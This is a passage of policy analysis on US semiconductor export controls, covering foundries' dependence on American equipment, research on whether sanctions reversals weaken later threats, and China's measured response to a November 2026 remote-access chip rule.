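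The strategy had limits. Thales Alenia abandoned the product line in 2013 during a US investigation, after an American supplier had wrongly described some parts as uncontrolled. Lost sales still helped persuade Congress to relax the satellite controls that year, although it kept the ban on sales to China. Avoiding American parts can therefore weaken support for a restriction even if companies continue to use some of them.

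A foundry would find this much harder, because it remains subject to the restrictions until it has removed every qualifying machine from its production line. Switching to ASML's machines would not easily free it either, because ASML makes light sources for its EUV systems in San Diego.

Evidence from advanced foundries suggests the opposite. Nikkei Asia reported in August 2025 that TSMC was removing Chinese machines from its 2 nm production lines, partly because of a proposed US law against them. TSMC evidently valued American customers and subsidies more than independence from American equipment.

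Chinese companies are the main exception. Huawei was making phones without American chips by late 2019, within months of being added to the US Entity List, but the foreign direct product rule then cut it off from TSMC. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese authorities were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of their equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. These purchases reduce future American leverage over China's foundries, but they give TSMC's other customers no immediate alternative.

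Most foreign foundries outside China therefore appear to have stayed with American equipment. But foundries choose machines years before using them, so a change may not show up in sales figures until it is well advanced. European companies complained earlier about the reach of US rules, which suggests that some suppliers would welcome an alternative. They might be more willing to switch for a cheaper non-American machine than because of legal risk alone.

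### Do reversals weaken later threats?

Trump had already lifted the ban on ZTE in 2018, and his administration reversed itself on design software, the H20 and the Affiliates Rule within a six-month period in 2025. Research on sanctions gives some reason to expect that such reversals make later threats less effective. In *Sending a Message* (2013), the political scientist Timothy Peterson found that countries were less likely to give in to an American sanctions threat if the United States had recently backed down from a threat against someone else, and more likely to if it had recently carried one out.

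Daryl Press argued against this view of reputation in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), a study of military crises. He found that leaders judge a threat mainly by the other side's current power and interests, and pay little attention to whether it kept its word in the past. If Press is right, China did not need the ZTE case to doubt American resolve in 2025, because it could see that American carmakers needed magnets.

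Both explanations fit China's behaviour in October 2025. China escalated after two American reversals that summer, which suggests it had learned that pressure worked. But it still controlled the supply of magnets, so its position was strong regardless of what had happened before. The cases are too few and too similar to separate the two explanations.

The foundries TSMC and Samsung, by contrast, halted orders within days in November 2026, after more than a year of American reversals in negotiations. They risked fines and the loss of American machines, and could not assume that a later deal would excuse an earlier violation. The reversals seem to have done little to weaken the threat of enforcement against foundries.

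A restriction meant to deny chips to China, rather than change its behaviour, works even if Chinese officials expect it to end, as long as foundries obey it in the meantime. But a Chinese company that loses and then regains access to American chips has good reason to keep paying for substitutes. Frequent reversals can therefore give China more chips without making its companies trust American suppliers much more.

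Reversing a restriction can make sense, since a government that never lifts one gives its target little reason to compromise. In the ZTE case, the United States obtained a fine and new management at the company. In return for suspending the Affiliates Rule, however, it only regained mineral supplies that China had begun withholding partly in response to American measures.

### China's response to the November 2026 rule

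China's foreign ministry called the November 2026 rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between Trump and Xi, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Neither ministry named a measure or a deadline. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week, and the summit ended without any tariff changes (China Briefing, *Shenzhen APEC 2026*, 2026).

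The United States then blacklisted Apex, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, over the risk of chips being rerouted to China. Alibaba denied any diversion and said it would "seek all legal avenues" to defend itself (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*).

On 24 November, China extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. It could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire three days later. Soon afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft, according to The Straits Times. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought Beijing had probably planned the extension before Jensen Huang returned to Nvidia, but might have announced it early to send Trump a message.

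China had responded much faster earlier in the year. On 31 July, the US Department of Homeland Security added more than 40 Chinese organisations to a forced-labour list. Five days later, China answered with export controls and other measures. It also cited earlier restrictions by the US telecoms regulator. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) reports the commerce ministry's claim that China had acted with restraint.

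The November rule could harm China much more. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. But the harm depends on how well the rule is enforced, so Beijing has a reason to wait. Xi also faces a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027 and has reason to keep relations with Washington stable until then.

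Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that China was showing "some patience" but still had many options. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing could escalate again if the next American chip measure went further. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Florida in December, a few weeks before the suspensions on both sides expire.
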